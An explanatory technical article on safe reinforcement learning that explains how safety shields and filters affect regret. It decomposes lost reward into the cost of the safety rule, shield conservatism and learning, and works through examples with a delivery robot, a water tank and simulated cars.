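# What safety costs a learning agent: conservative shields and regret under safety constraints

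## Shields, safe sets and regret

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, observes the result, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. This is a poor way to learn where errors do damage. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) sort the remedies into three groups. Engineers can change the reward so that dangerous actions score badly, add a second signal that measures danger and set a limit on it, or place a program between the agent and the world to stop dangerous actions before they happen.

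Such a program is called a shield, or a safety filter in control engineering. It must allow or block each action before the result is known, so it may also block actions that would have done no harm. If the best safe way of doing the job includes one of those actions, the agent never learns that way, however long it trains. Researchers in formal verification, control engineering and learning theory have taken different approaches to studying how large this loss is and how much a safety rule slows learning.

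### The learning problem

Consider a robot that carries parcels from a depot to customers in a town with a canal. At each junction it picks a street and a speed. The usual model for such a task is a Markov decision process. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, build it from five parts:

- the states, here the robot's position, speed and battery charge;
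- the actions, here the next street and how fast to take it;
- the transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every state and action (on wet cobbles the robot may skid);
- the reward for each action in each state, on a scale from 0 to 1;
- the discount factor γ, a number below 1 that shrinks a reward t steps away to γᵗ times its size.

"Markov" means the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. The robot does not know these probabilities at the start.

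A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its value is the average total discounted reward it earns from a given starting state, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]. With γ = 0.99 the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so no policy has a value above 100, and rewards many hundreds of steps away hardly count. A second version of the model drops the discount and divides time into episodes of H steps. Each episode is one delivery trip, and a policy's value is its average total reward per trip. This version assumes that every trip starts from the depot whatever happened on the last one, which is false if the robot has sunk in a canal.

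### Harmless now, but doomed

Suppose a steep ramp leads down to the canal, and the robot fails if it enters the water. Halfway down the ramp at full speed, the robot has not yet failed, but it needs eight metres to stop and the water is five metres away. Every policy from this state ends in failure, so a rule that forbids only the last step into the water applies too late to prevent it.

A safe set is a set of non-failure states from which some policy can keep the agent inside the set forever. The largest such set is the maximal safe set. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) illustrates it with a toy spaceship that has five states. State 5 is a crash. In states 1, 2 and 3, some action keeps the ship flying forever. In state 4, the ship has not crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. The maximal safe set is therefore states 1, 2 and 3. The ship cannot return from state 3 to state 1 or 2,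 so an agent in a safe state may still be unable to undo its choices.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines an action as safe if every next state it could lead to lies in the maximal safe set. The robot's critical decision therefore comes at the top of the ramp. In an example from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), a water tank must stay below 100 litres. Up to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. A tank at 94 litres is still within the limit, but opening the valve could add 6 litres and bring it to 100.

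### Two places for a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues put the shield either before the agent or after it. When the shield comes before, it gives the robot a list of the safe actions at each junction, and the robot chooses from the list. When the shield comes after, the robot proposes an action, and the shield replaces it only if it is unsafe. For example, if the robot proposes taking the ramp at full speed, the shield makes it take the ramp at walking pace.

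The first arrangement needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Könighofer and colleagues note that several common algorithms have versions that do. The second works with any agent, even one that has finished training and has no information about the shield. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. When the shield substitutes an action, the reward belongs to an action the agent did not choose, which complicates how the reward is recorded and can slow learning. Two shields that classify the same actions as safe permit the same behaviour in either arrangement. The limit on final performance therefore comes from the classification, which is only as good as the model of the environment behind it.

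### Regret and sample complexity

Theorists measure the speed of learning in two ways. Sample complexity is the number of interactions that an agent needs before it can deliver, with high probability, a policy whose value is within a chosen distance ε of the best. Regret adds up what the agent loses along the way. If V is the value of the best safe policy and Vₖ the value of the policy that the robot follows on trip k, then after K trips

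Regret(K) = Σₖ (V − Vₖ), with k running from 1 to K.

In problems without a safety rule, the benchmark V is the value of the best policy. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, argues for sample complexity where mistakes do serious harm, since a clinical trial cannot give patients a harmful treatment for thousands of rounds while the average improves. But neither regret nor sample complexity by itself measures injuries, so an agent can score well on both while wrecking many robots, provided that each wreck reduces its reward by only a bounded amount.

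If regret grows in proportion to K, the robot's average loss per trip, Regret(K)/K, stays the same however many trips it makes. If regret grows more slowly than K, the average loss shrinks towards zero and average performance approaches the benchmark. For example, if regret is 10√K, it is 100 after 100 trips, or one unit per trip, and 1,000 after 10,000 trips, or a tenth of a unit per trip. Regret also determines a sample complexity, the number of trips needed to get within a given error ε of the best policy. A policy picked at random from the K that the robot has used falls short of the best by Regret(K)/K on average. In this example, that shortfall drops below ε once K exceeds 100/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many trips.

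The square root in this example is the usual standard. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) derives it from coin flips. Suppose two routes differ by ε in their chance of an on-time delivery. The robot needs on the order of 1/ε² trips to tell them apart, because the random error in an average over N trips shrinks only like 1/√N. In K trips it therefore cannot reliably detect a difference of about 1/√K. It will take the worse route on a sizeable share of its trips and lose about K × 1/√K = √K in total. With n routes the figure is √(nK), and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. Regret can grow far more slowly on a problem with a clear gap between routes.

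The same holds for Markov decision processes. With S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps, the lower bound in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) is √(H³SAK), up to a constant. Chen and colleagues analyse an algorithm, UCB-VI, whose guarantee matches this bound up to logarithmic factors, but only once K passes roughly S³AH³. For a small town with 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per trip, that is 32 billion trips. Later work aimed to remove this requirement. The growth rate is still the natural yardstick for safe learning. If an agent's regret under a safety rule also grows as √K, the rule has not changed the rate at which the agent learns, although it may have greatly changed the constant factor.

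### What "safe" can demand

A hard constraint applies at every step. For example, the robot must never enter the water, or must never exceed walking pace on the ramp. The strict form in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) requires the safety cost of each step to stay below a threshold with probability one.

An expected-cost budget is weaker. It limits the average total safety cost of an episode, and a Markov decision process with such a budget is called a constrained Markov decision process. Budgets are popular partly because costs add up in the same way as rewards, so much of the existing mathematics carries over. They suit harms that accumulate, such as brake wear, but are poorly suited to disasters. A budget of 0.01 falls into the canal per trip allows a policy under which the robot falls in once every hundred trips on average,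 and over 1,000 independent trips it will almost certainly fall in at least once. Oh and colleagues reject budgets for safety-critical systems for this reason.

A limit on total violation applies to the whole course of learning. If Cₖ is the expected cost of the policy on trip k and b is the budget, the total violation is the sum of max(0, Cₖ − b) over all trips. Without the max, a cautious trip would offset a reckless one. With a budget of 1, for example, two trips with expected costs of 2 and 0 would give a total violation of 0, although the first exceeded the budget by 1. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) states some of its guarantees without the max and notes that this weaker form permits "error cancellations". Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, object that avoiding one collision does not repair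 an earlier crash.

Stradi and colleagues study three levels of strictness: total violation that grows more slowly than the number of episodes, total violation that stays below a fixed constant, and no violation in any episode. They call all three "hard", although the limits are expected-cost budgets. The first level can still allow many violations. By the reasoning in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), if total violation over K episodes grows like √K, at most about √K/ε episodes can exceed the budget by ε or more. For 10,000 episodes and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, that allows 1,000 such episodes.

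### Certainty and high probability

Some shields guarantee safety, provided their model of the environment is correct. They guard against every event the model allows, however unlikely, which can lower the agent's reward. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone in a grid where wind had a 5% probability of pushing it off course. Their shields tolerated a risk of 0, 3 or 5% over the next 20 steps. With a tolerance of 3 or 5%, the drone learned to fly between two buildings, but with zero tolerance it flew all the way round them and ended with a lower reward.

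In that experiment, the probability comes from the wind. An agent that estimates danger from its own experience also faces the probability that its data lead to a wrong estimate. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the randomness of learning, every policy the agent runs meets an expected-cost budget, where δ is a small number the designer chooses. Because the budget limits the average over trips, a single trip may exceed it even when the guarantee holds.

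### Optimism, pessimism and the central question

To reason about misleading data, we use a confidence interval, a range around an observed average that contains the true average with a stated probability. For N independent observations between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the true average is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) of the observed average with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05 and N = 100, this distance is 0.136.

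Suppose the robot's usual route, the main road, earns a reward of 0.75 per trip at no safety cost. The alternative is the canal towpath, where engineers walked beside the robot on 100 trial trips and found an average reward of 0.70 and an average safety cost of 0.10. Based on these trials, the towpath's true average reward plausibly lies between 0.56 and 0.84, and its true average safety cost between 0 and 0.24. The town bans any route whose true average safety cost is above 0.20.

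Optimism means acting as though the most favourable plausible case were true, a principle that *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) calls a cornerstone of the field. Since 0.84 is more than 0.75, an optimistic robot should try the towpath. Either it gains or, if the guess was wrong, the new data shrink the interval. This reasoning fails for safety, because a wrong optimistic guess does the harm that the safety rule was meant to prevent. The shield is therefore pessimistic and judges safety by the worst plausible value. Since 0.24 is more than 0.20, it blocks the towpath.

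About 185 towpath trips with the same average cost would narrow the interval enough for the shield to allow the towpath. The robot has made only 100, and the shield blocks any more. If the towpath's true reward is 0.80, the robot now loses 0.05 in reward on every trip, so its regret grows in proportion to K.

Oh and colleagues prove that an agent can still find the best safe policy if its shield blocks only actions that could leave the maximal safe set. Such a shield requires the safety of every action to be known already, so the result doesn't cover an agent that is kept from testing doubtful actions. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* notes that an agent without prior knowledge must try an action at least once to learn that it is unsafe. Stradi and colleagues cite a proof that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can both keep every episode safe with high probability and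 have regret that grows more slowly than time, even when the task is a single repeated choice. They add the assumption that the agent knows a policy that stays strictly within the safety limit.

The main road gives the robot such a policy, but whether this helps depends on the form of the rule. If the town limited the average cost per trip instead of banning routes, the robot could choose its route at random before each trip, taking the towpath with a probability of five in six. Even if the towpath had its worst plausible cost, the robot's average would stay just under 0.20, and it would soon collect the 85 observations it lacks.

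## Three sources of lost reward and how to compute them

A robot that may not use a harmless towpath loses reward because of its shield. It may also lose reward because the safety rule forbids something lucrative, or because it has not finished learning. Each loss has a different remedy, so it helps to calculate them separately. Let U be the value of the best unconstrained policy and W the value of the best policy the shield allows. With V (for the best safe policy) and Vₖ (for the policy on trip k) as in the definition of regret,

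U − Vₖ = (U − V) + (V − W) + (W − Vₖ).

The first bracket is the reward lost to the safety rule, the second is the conservatism gap, and the third is the reward lost while learning inside the shield. If the shield allows only safe behaviour, none of the three can be negative, because the best policy in a set is at least as good as the best policy in any subset. If the shield lets some unsafe actions through, W can exceed V, but the apparent gain comes from breaking the safety rule.

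Only changing the safety rule can reduce the loss it causes. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) points out that even an optimal solution to the safe learning problem may earn less than unconstrained learning. The conservatism gap shrinks when the shield has a better model or more data, and it is zero if the shield blocks only what is unsafe. More training lowers only the third loss.

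Suppose the robot makes one trip a day and has three routes. A shortcut over thin ice earns a reward of 12 but is unsafe. A bridge earns 10 and a road earns 8, and both are safe. The shield correctly blocks the shortcut, but it also blocks the bridge because it has no data on the bridge's strength. The robot therefore loses 12 − 10 = 2 a day to the safety rule and another 10 − 8 = 2 a day to the shield's conservatism. It also loses reward while learning which lanes and departure times suit the road. Suppose this loss totals 5√K over K days.

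Over 1,000 days, the agent loses 2,000 in reward to the rule, 2,000 to conservatism and about 158 to learning. The loss from learning exceeds the loss from conservatism only for the first six days. Halving the loss from learning would recover 79, while getting the bridge certified at the start would recover 2,000.

A similar split appears in the theory of bandits, problems where each decision is a single step that does not affect the next. *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (2023) divides each step's regret into a part due to choosing actions optimistically and a part due to staying within the constraint.

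### Why a fixed shield makes regret grow linearly

Regret is measured from V, so it leaves out the price of the rule. Let g = V − W be the conservatism gap per trip. Adding up K trips gives

Regret(K) = K·g + Σₖ (W − Vₖ).

The sum on the right is the regret inside the shield. It is never negative, so total regret is at least K·g, whatever learning algorithm the robot uses. In the example, the average loss is 2.158 a day after 1,000 days and 2.005 after a million, approaching 2 instead of zero. An algorithm proven to have √K regret among the actions its shield allows can therefore still have linear regret against the best safe policy.

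This argument assumes that the shield never changes. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, prove a version for learners that update their estimate of what is safe. In each round, their learner picks an action, sees the loss every action would have brought, and can request a noisy measurement of the constraint at the action it picked. With high probability, it must satisfy the constraint in every round.

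Suppose a learner starts with a set of safe actions, each at least c worse than the best safe action. Suppose also that knowing the constraint exactly on this set would not prove any other action safe. Then the learner can never justify leaving the set, and its regret after K rounds is at least K·c.

The simplest case is a learner whose only known safe action is the zero vector. The constraint value is the product of the action and an unknown vector, so it is always zero at that action. The learner's measurements there contain only noise, and it stays at zero forever. In a related linear problem, the learner starts with a ball of safe actions of radius b, so it can test every direction. Sridharan and Yoo's algorithm then has regret of order √K/b, ignoring the dimension and logarithms. They also show that the obstacle comes from requiring safety in every round. A learner that only has to keep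 the accumulated constraint value small can try doubtful actions, which removes the extra difficulty.

Suppose the robot's sensors measure the bridge as it drives past, and after 200 days the data are good enough for the shield to allow the bridge. The robot loses 2 × 200 = 400 to conservatism in those 200 days and nothing after that. If the loss from learning is still 158, regret over 1,000 days is 558 instead of 2,158. If the robot has to learn to use the bridge from scratch, the loss from learning is 5√200 + 5√800, or about 212, and regret is about 612. In both cases the average daily loss now tends to zero.

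Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, prove a bound with the same two parts. They model reward and safety as samples from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over smooth functions. Their algorithm, SGP-UCB, picks at random from a set of known safe actions for K₀ rounds. After that it chooses optimistically among all the actions it can show to be safe. Its regret is at most

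B·K₀ + (a term that grows like √K, up to logarithms),

where B bounds the difference in reward between any two actions. The length K₀ of the first phase is proportional to 1/ε², again up to logarithms, where ε is a safety margin that the designer chooses. Halving the margin makes the first phase about four times as long. How fast a learned safe set can grow depends on the problem, but here the first phase is short enough for total regret to grow more slowly than K. In simulations of 500 rounds, Amani and colleagues also ran a version without the first phase. Its safe set never expanded properly, and its regret was almost linear.

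### From blocked steps to lost reward

When a trip consists of one choice between routes, the gap can be found by subtraction. In a longer task, a blocked action can change everything that follows. The performance difference lemma lets us add up these effects step by step. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) names a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford as one of the first to state the lemma.

The lemma uses a quantity called the advantage. Under a policy π, the advantage A(s, a) of action a in state s is what the agent gains, in expected discounted reward, by taking a once and then following π, compared with following π straight away. For any second policy π′ with the same starting state, the lemma states that

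value of π′ − value of π = (average of A(s, a) over the steps of π′) / (1 − γ).

The average gives the step at time t a weight of (1 − γ)γᵗ, so that the weights add up to 1.

*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives a short proof. Let v(s) be the value of π from state s, and let the agent follow π′. The expected advantage at step t is the average of rₜ + γv(sₜ₊₁) − v(sₜ). If we multiply this by γᵗ and sum over all steps, the γᵗ⁺¹v(sₜ₊₁) from each step cancels with the −γᵗ⁺¹v(sₜ₊₁) from the next. This leaves the total discounted reward of π′ minus v(s₀), the value of π.

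To bound the conservatism gap, let π′ be the best safe policy and π the best policy inside the shield. No allowed action can have a positive advantage under π. If one did, the agent could take it whenever it reached that state and earn more without ever triggering the shield, so π would not have been the best. Allowed actions therefore contribute zero or less to the average, and only blocked actions can contribute a positive amount. Let ρ be the discounted share of the best safe policy's steps that the shield would block, and let L be the largest advantage on any of those steps, which is the largest loss per block. Then

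g ≤ ρL / (1 − γ).

For example, with ρ = 0.2, L = 1 and γ = 0.9, the gap is at most 0.2 × 1 / 0.1 = 2. The weights γᵗ add up to 10, so the best safe policy takes the equivalent of two blocked steps, each worth at most 1.

The true gap can be this large. Suppose that at every step the robot has a 20% chance of meeting a canal, whatever it did before. Crossing is safe and earns a reward of 1, but the shield forces a detour that earns 0. The robot loses an average of 0.2 per step, for a total of 0.2 × 10 = 2.

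A blocked action may take the best safe policy into states outside the shield's safe set. Suppose a bridge takes three steps to cross. The shield blocks the first step, so the best policy inside the shield never gets onto the bridge and is not defined there. To apply the lemma, we can give it any fallback, such as turning round. But if the fallback is poor, carrying on across the bridge may have a large advantage over it. Every step from a state outside the shield's set must therefore count as blocked. In this example, ρ must include all three steps, and L must be at least as large as the largest advantage on any of them.

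The bound can also be too high, because it drops the negative terms. Suppose a trip by road earns a total undiscounted reward of 8 and a trip over the bridge earns 10. The shield lets the robot drive up to the bridge but not onto it, so a robot that drives there has to turn back and earns only 5. Driving to the bridge then has an advantage of 5 − 8 = −3, and crossing it has an advantage of 10 − 5 = 5. These add up to the true gap of 2, but the bound includes only the 5.

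The number of times a shield intervenes during training is a poor guide to the gap, because the share ρ describes the best safe policy rather than the learner. A shield may interrupt an untrained learner thousands of times and still leave no gap, if the best safe policy never proposes an action the shield would block. A shield may also rarely intervene because the learner has stopped trying to use the bridge, even though the gap is 2 a day. An engineer with a full model of the environment can calculate the gap directly by solving the task twice, once with all the safe actions and once with only those the shield allows. Without such a model, ρ and L are themselves estimates.

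Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, published a closely related bound. Their shield hands control to a backup policy when a proposed action looks too much riskier than what the backup would do. During training, the learner treats each intervention as the end of the episode, with a penalty of 1. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the final policy falls short of any comparison policy by at most

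2P / (1 − γ) + ε.

Here P is the probability that the comparison policy triggers the shield at some point, averaged over time horizons with discounted weights, and ε is the error left over from training. The paper calls this loss "the price we pay" for keeping the agent safe.

Because P is the chance of at least one block, Wagener and colleagues' bound in effect counts all reward after the first block as lost. In the canal example, P is about 0.64 and the bound is about 12.9, more than the 10 that any policy could earn. Their bound is tighter when a single blocked step leads out of the shield's set for good. Suppose the best safe policy has a 1% chance of taking such a step at the start. Then ρ is 0.01 and L could be as high as 10, so ρL/(1 − γ) is 1, while their bound is 0.18.

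Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, instead use the lemma to compare a policy with and without a filter. Their bound on the loss is √2·γ·a·√D / (1 − γ)², where a is the largest absolute advantage and D limits how much the filter changes the policy's action probabilities in any state, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. With γ = 0.9 and a = 1, D must be below about 0.00025 to guarantee a loss of at most 2. The bound is this loose because it uses the worst state instead of an average over the states the agent visits, and it counts every change to the policy as a possible loss, even changes that help.

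### How the benchmark changes the result

Researchers compare safe learners with at least four policies: the best unconstrained one, the best truly safe one, the best one the learner can reach through steps it can certify, and the best one inside the shield. The table shows the robot's regret over 1,000 days against each. The robot loses 158 in reward to learning throughout. In the first case, no permitted trip gives any data on the bridge, so the best reachable policy earns 8 a day. In the second, the shield allows the bridge after 200 days, and the best reachable policy earns 10 a day.

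| Benchmark | Reward per day | Regret if the bridge stays blocked | Regret if the bridge opens after 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best unconstrained policy | 12 | 4,158 | 2,558 |
| Best safe policy | 10 | 2,158 | 558 |
| Best reachable policy | 8 or 10 | 158 | 558 |
| Best policy inside the initial shield | 8 | 158 | −1,442 |

The robot that never crosses the bridge looks better under the third benchmark than the one that does, although it earns 1,600 less. Regret is negative in the last row because the robot ends up earning more than its first shield would have allowed.

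Measuring regret against the best unconstrained policy helps someone decide whether to have the rule at all, but it counts the reward lost by obeying the rule as the learner's regret. Oh and colleagues use the best safe policy instead, so their result that a shield need not reduce final performance leaves out the reward lost to the rule itself. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019), by the same three researchers who later analysed SGP-UCB, also measures regret against the best truly safe action.

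SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, uses the third benchmark. As Amani and colleagues describe it, the reachable set starts with the actions known to be safe. The procedure assumes a limit on how fast the safety score can change between similar actions, and adds any action whose score must therefore exceed the threshold by a margin. It repeats this until no more actions can be added.

The reachable set may leave out large safe regions. Suppose a bridge sways dangerously only when the robot crosses at between 7 and 9 km/h. A robot that starts at 5 km/h can gradually increase its speed towards 7, but it can never certify 10 km/h, because any evidence from lower speeds strong enough to certify 10 would also certify 8, which is dangerous. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) states this limit and guarantees a near-optimal result only within the reachable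 set.

In a Markov decision process, the agent must also be able to get to a safe state and back. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) add a state to their certified set only if the agent can enter it from states already in the set and later return to them. They guarantee a near-optimal policy within the safe states the agent can reach this way. In tests on artificial grids and data from Martian terrain, their algorithm found nearly three times as many safe states as an earlier method based on Gaussian processes. A guarantee relative to each method's own certified states would not reflect that difference.

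SGP-UCB's benchmark is the best action that clears the safety threshold by at least ε, whether or not small certified steps lead to it. For the same margin, this benchmark is at least as high as SafeOpt's. But the algorithm needs a richer set of known safe actions at the start. If the constraint is linear in d dimensions, d linearly independent actions are enough.

In Amani and colleagues' simulations, SGP-UCB performed poorly with a small starting set, but with a large one it had lower regret than two rival methods whose reachable sets did not contain the best action. The margin can also lose reward that isn't counted as regret. If the best safe action lies exactly on the limit and gives 0.1 more reward per round than the best action with a margin, the uncounted loss over 1,000 rounds is 100.

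A shield can be optimal by one benchmark but conservative by another. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use samples to find a range of plausible transition probabilities and build a shield for the whole range. They prove that the shield allows every policy that is safe under all the plausible probabilities, so it has no gap relative to the best of those policies. Until more samples narrow the range, however, it blocks policies that are safe under the true probabilities but not under all the plausible ones. In their experiments, the agent's reward rose with the number of samples.

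A filter can appear to add reward if the benchmark is an existing policy without the filter. Jun and Joa simulated a car that could park in any of four places. In one scenario, the unfiltered policy drove the car into a wall, while their filter steered it to a free space on the other side.

Results also differ in which of the learner's policies they compare with the benchmark. Wagener and colleagues' bound covers only the policy at the end of training. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) object that an agent with this kind of guarantee may perform arbitrarily badly while it explores. They bound the total regret over all episodes, measured against the best policy that truly meets an expected-cost budget. Their proof assumes that the agent starts with a safe policy and that the best safe policy's expected cost is strictly below the budget, though the gap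 may be arbitrarily small.

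## Shields that block only what is unsafe

To build a shield with no conservatism gap, engineers must work out exactly which actions are unsafe before the agent starts to learn. Alshiekh and colleagues do this by treating safety as a game between the agent and its environment. They illustrate the method with a water tank.

### Building a shield as a game

The first step is to turn the safety rule into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that changes state whenever it reads an observation and an action. The tank must not overflow or run dry. The valve must also keep each new setting, open or closed, for three seconds, so the automaton has to record how recently the valve changed. If the controller breaks the rule, the automaton enters an error state.

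A second automaton, called the abstraction, describes what could happen next in the environment, without giving probabilities. In it, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres a second while the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 litres a second while it is closed. The abstraction may be much coarser than the real environment, but it must allow everything that can happen there.

Together the two automata define a two-player game. In each round the environment picks an observation, and then the agent picks an action. The agent loses if the rule automaton enters its error state while the environment is still behaving as the abstraction allows. If the environment does something the abstraction rules out, the agent wins. The game for the tank has 602 states.

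The next step is to find the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can keep from ever losing, whatever the environment does. The standard method starts with every state in which the agent has not lost, then repeatedly deletes any state from which the environment can force the game out of the remaining set. Suppose the tank holds 98 litres and the valve is open and must stay open for one more second. The level could reach the limit of 100, so the method deletes this state. It then deletes the state with 96 litres and two seconds left, because one second later the tank could be in the state already deleted.

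The shield allows an action only if it keeps the game in the winning region. At 94 litres it blocks opening the valve, because that could lead to the deleted state at 96. Below 4 litres it blocks closing the valve, because three seconds of outflow could empty the tank. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) gives the same definition in other words, saying that the shield allows the actions after which the controller can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does.

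### Least restrictive for a whole class of environments

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield is minimally interfering. When the shield blocks an action after some history, it does so because the environment could then force a violation. They construct a second environment in which every observation that the abstraction allows is equally likely. A violation of a safety rule always happens after a finite number of steps, and each of those steps has a positive probability in the second environment. An agent that takes the blocked action therefore has some chance of breaking the rule, whatever it does afterwards, so any shield that allowed the action would be unsafe there.

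However, the second environment may not be the real one. Suppose the real inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres a second. Opening the valve at 95 litres would then bring the tank to at most 99.5 litres, which is safe, but a shield built for an inflow of 2 litres a second still blocks it. The proof shows that no shield can do better with the same abstraction, but it doesn't limit the conservatism gap in the real tank. The gap is zero if the abstraction allows exactly the events that have a positive probability, because every blocked action then carries a real risk. If the real inflow can reach 2.5 litres a second, the abstraction is too narrow, and the shield allows the valve to open at 93 litres even though the tank can then overflow.

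A shield must also leave the agent with a problem it can learn to solve. Alshiekh and colleagues combine the environment and the shield into one process. Each of its states pairs an environment state with a shield state, and its only actions are those the shield allows. This process is an ordinary Markov decision process, so any algorithm that converges on such processes also converges here, to the best policy the shield allows.

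The argument has two conditions. First, the learner must observe the shield's state. At 50 litres, whether the valve may close depends on when it last opened. If the learner observes only the water level, the shield will sometimes allow and sometimes block the same action in what looks like the same state, so the process is no longer Markov to the learner. The learner doesn't need the shield's state if the safety rule depends only on the current observation and that observation also determines the abstraction's state.

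The second condition applies to shields that replace actions. When the agent proposes nothing safe, the shield must draw the replacement from a probability distribution that may depend on the state and on what the agent proposed, but must not change over time. If the shield replaced full speed with walking pace in the first week and with a detour in the second, the agent's experience from the first week would be misleading.

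In the tank experiment, agents with and without a shield both found an optimal policy for saving energy, and the shielded agents found it sooner. But in one grid world, only agents that could submit a ranked list of three actions and were not penalized for corrections found the best path.

### The perfect-filter theorem

Oh and colleagues show when the best policy inside a shield is as good as the best safe policy. They define a perfect filter φ, which turns each proposed action a in state s into an executed action φ(s, a). For every state in the maximal safe set, it must satisfy two conditions:

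- φ(s, a) is safe, whatever the agent proposes;
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

They then treat the filter as part of the environment. The agent may propose any action, and it receives the reward and next state from the action that is executed. The agent needs no information about the filter.

The theorem has three parts. First, the agent never leaves the maximal safe set, whatever algorithm it uses. Second, any algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted processes with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered process. Third, if a policy is within ε of the best value in the filtered process, then running it through the same filter gives a result within ε of the best safe policy.

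The first claim follows from the first condition if every episode starts in the maximal safe set. The second holds because a filter that never changes turns one stationary process into another. The third requires a proof, using Bellman operators, that the optimal value is the same in both problems.

A Bellman operator takes a guess f at the value of every state and returns a better one. Let Q(s, a) be the reward for action a in state s plus γ times the average of f over the next states. The operators for the filtered process and for the original process restricted to safe actions are

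- filtered: new f(s) = the maximum of Q(s, φ(s, a)) over all actions a;
- safe: new f(s) = the maximum of Q(s, a) over safe actions a.

The first condition ensures that φ(s, a) is always a safe action, so every number in the filtered maximum also appears in the safe maximum. The converse holds because safe actions pass through unchanged, by the second condition. Both maxima are therefore taken over the same numbers, and the two operators are identical. Each application of the operator multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most γ, so repeated application leads to a single function, which is the best value in both problems.

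When the shield filters its proposals, the learned policy produces exactly the same states and rewards in the original process as in the filtered one. So if its value is at most ε below the optimum in the filtered process, it is also at most ε below that of the best safe policy in the original process.

For example, suppose Q at the top of the ramp is 6 for walking pace and 5 for the road, and full speed is unsafe. If the filter replaces full speed with walking pace, the filtered maximum is over 6, 5 and 6. If it replaces full speed with the road, the maximum is over 6, 5 and 5. Both give 6, so the choice of replacement does not affect the best achievable value. But if the filter also replaces walking pace with the road, all three values are 5 and the agent loses 1.

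The second condition therefore removes the conservatism gap, but it is the hardest to meet because the filter has to recognise every safe action. For a single task, the filter would only have to avoid blocking one best safe policy, but engineers who already knew that policy would not need an agent to learn it. The theorem also assumes that the maximal safe set is not empty, that the environment and rewards do not change over time, and that the algorithm still explores enough when the filter alters its actions.

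The theorem gives no rate of convergence, which Oh and colleagues leave to future work. For finite episodic problems, the same idea gives a worst-case rate. The filtered process is an ordinary Markov decision process with no more states or actions than the original. An algorithm with √K regret on every process of that size therefore also has √K regret on the filtered process, measured against the best safe policy. This is only an upper bound, and a filter may make a particular task easier or harder to learn.

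### Tests on a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. In the Goal task, a two-wheeled car had to reach a goal without hitting any of four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it had to follow a circle as fast as possible without crossing a wall. The car's observations have 72 dimensions in Goal and 40 in Circle. Dynamic programming can compute a maximal safe set accurately, but only up to about six dimensions, so neither of the filters they tested was perfect.

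Both filters used a learned fallback policy that tries to keep the car safe. The value-based filter used a neural network to estimate whether the car could still stay safe, and handed control to the fallback policy if the estimate was too low. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the simulated car stopped without an accident. A stopped car is safe in these tasks, so this check guarantees safety.

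The team trained agents under each filter with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm. They compared these agents with unfiltered SAC, where a violation ended the episode, and with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which aims to keep expected cost within a budget. They ran each method with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps per run on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

The rollout-based filter had no violations in either task. The value-based filter had some, because its network made errors, but fewer than SAC or CPO. CPO had the most violations on Goal, and SAC had the most on Circle. These counts cover only the task policy's training. The fallback policy had already trained for two million steps, 20 times as many as the task policy was allowed on Goal.

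On Goal, agents under both filters earned about as much as unfiltered SAC. CPO earned much less within the step limit but caught up when it ran longer. On Circle, the agent under the rollout-based filter learned fastest and earned clearly more than the others. Oh and colleagues suggest that driving fast near the wall brings both reward and crashes, and that the filter helped by keeping the agent's data focused on useful, safe driving.

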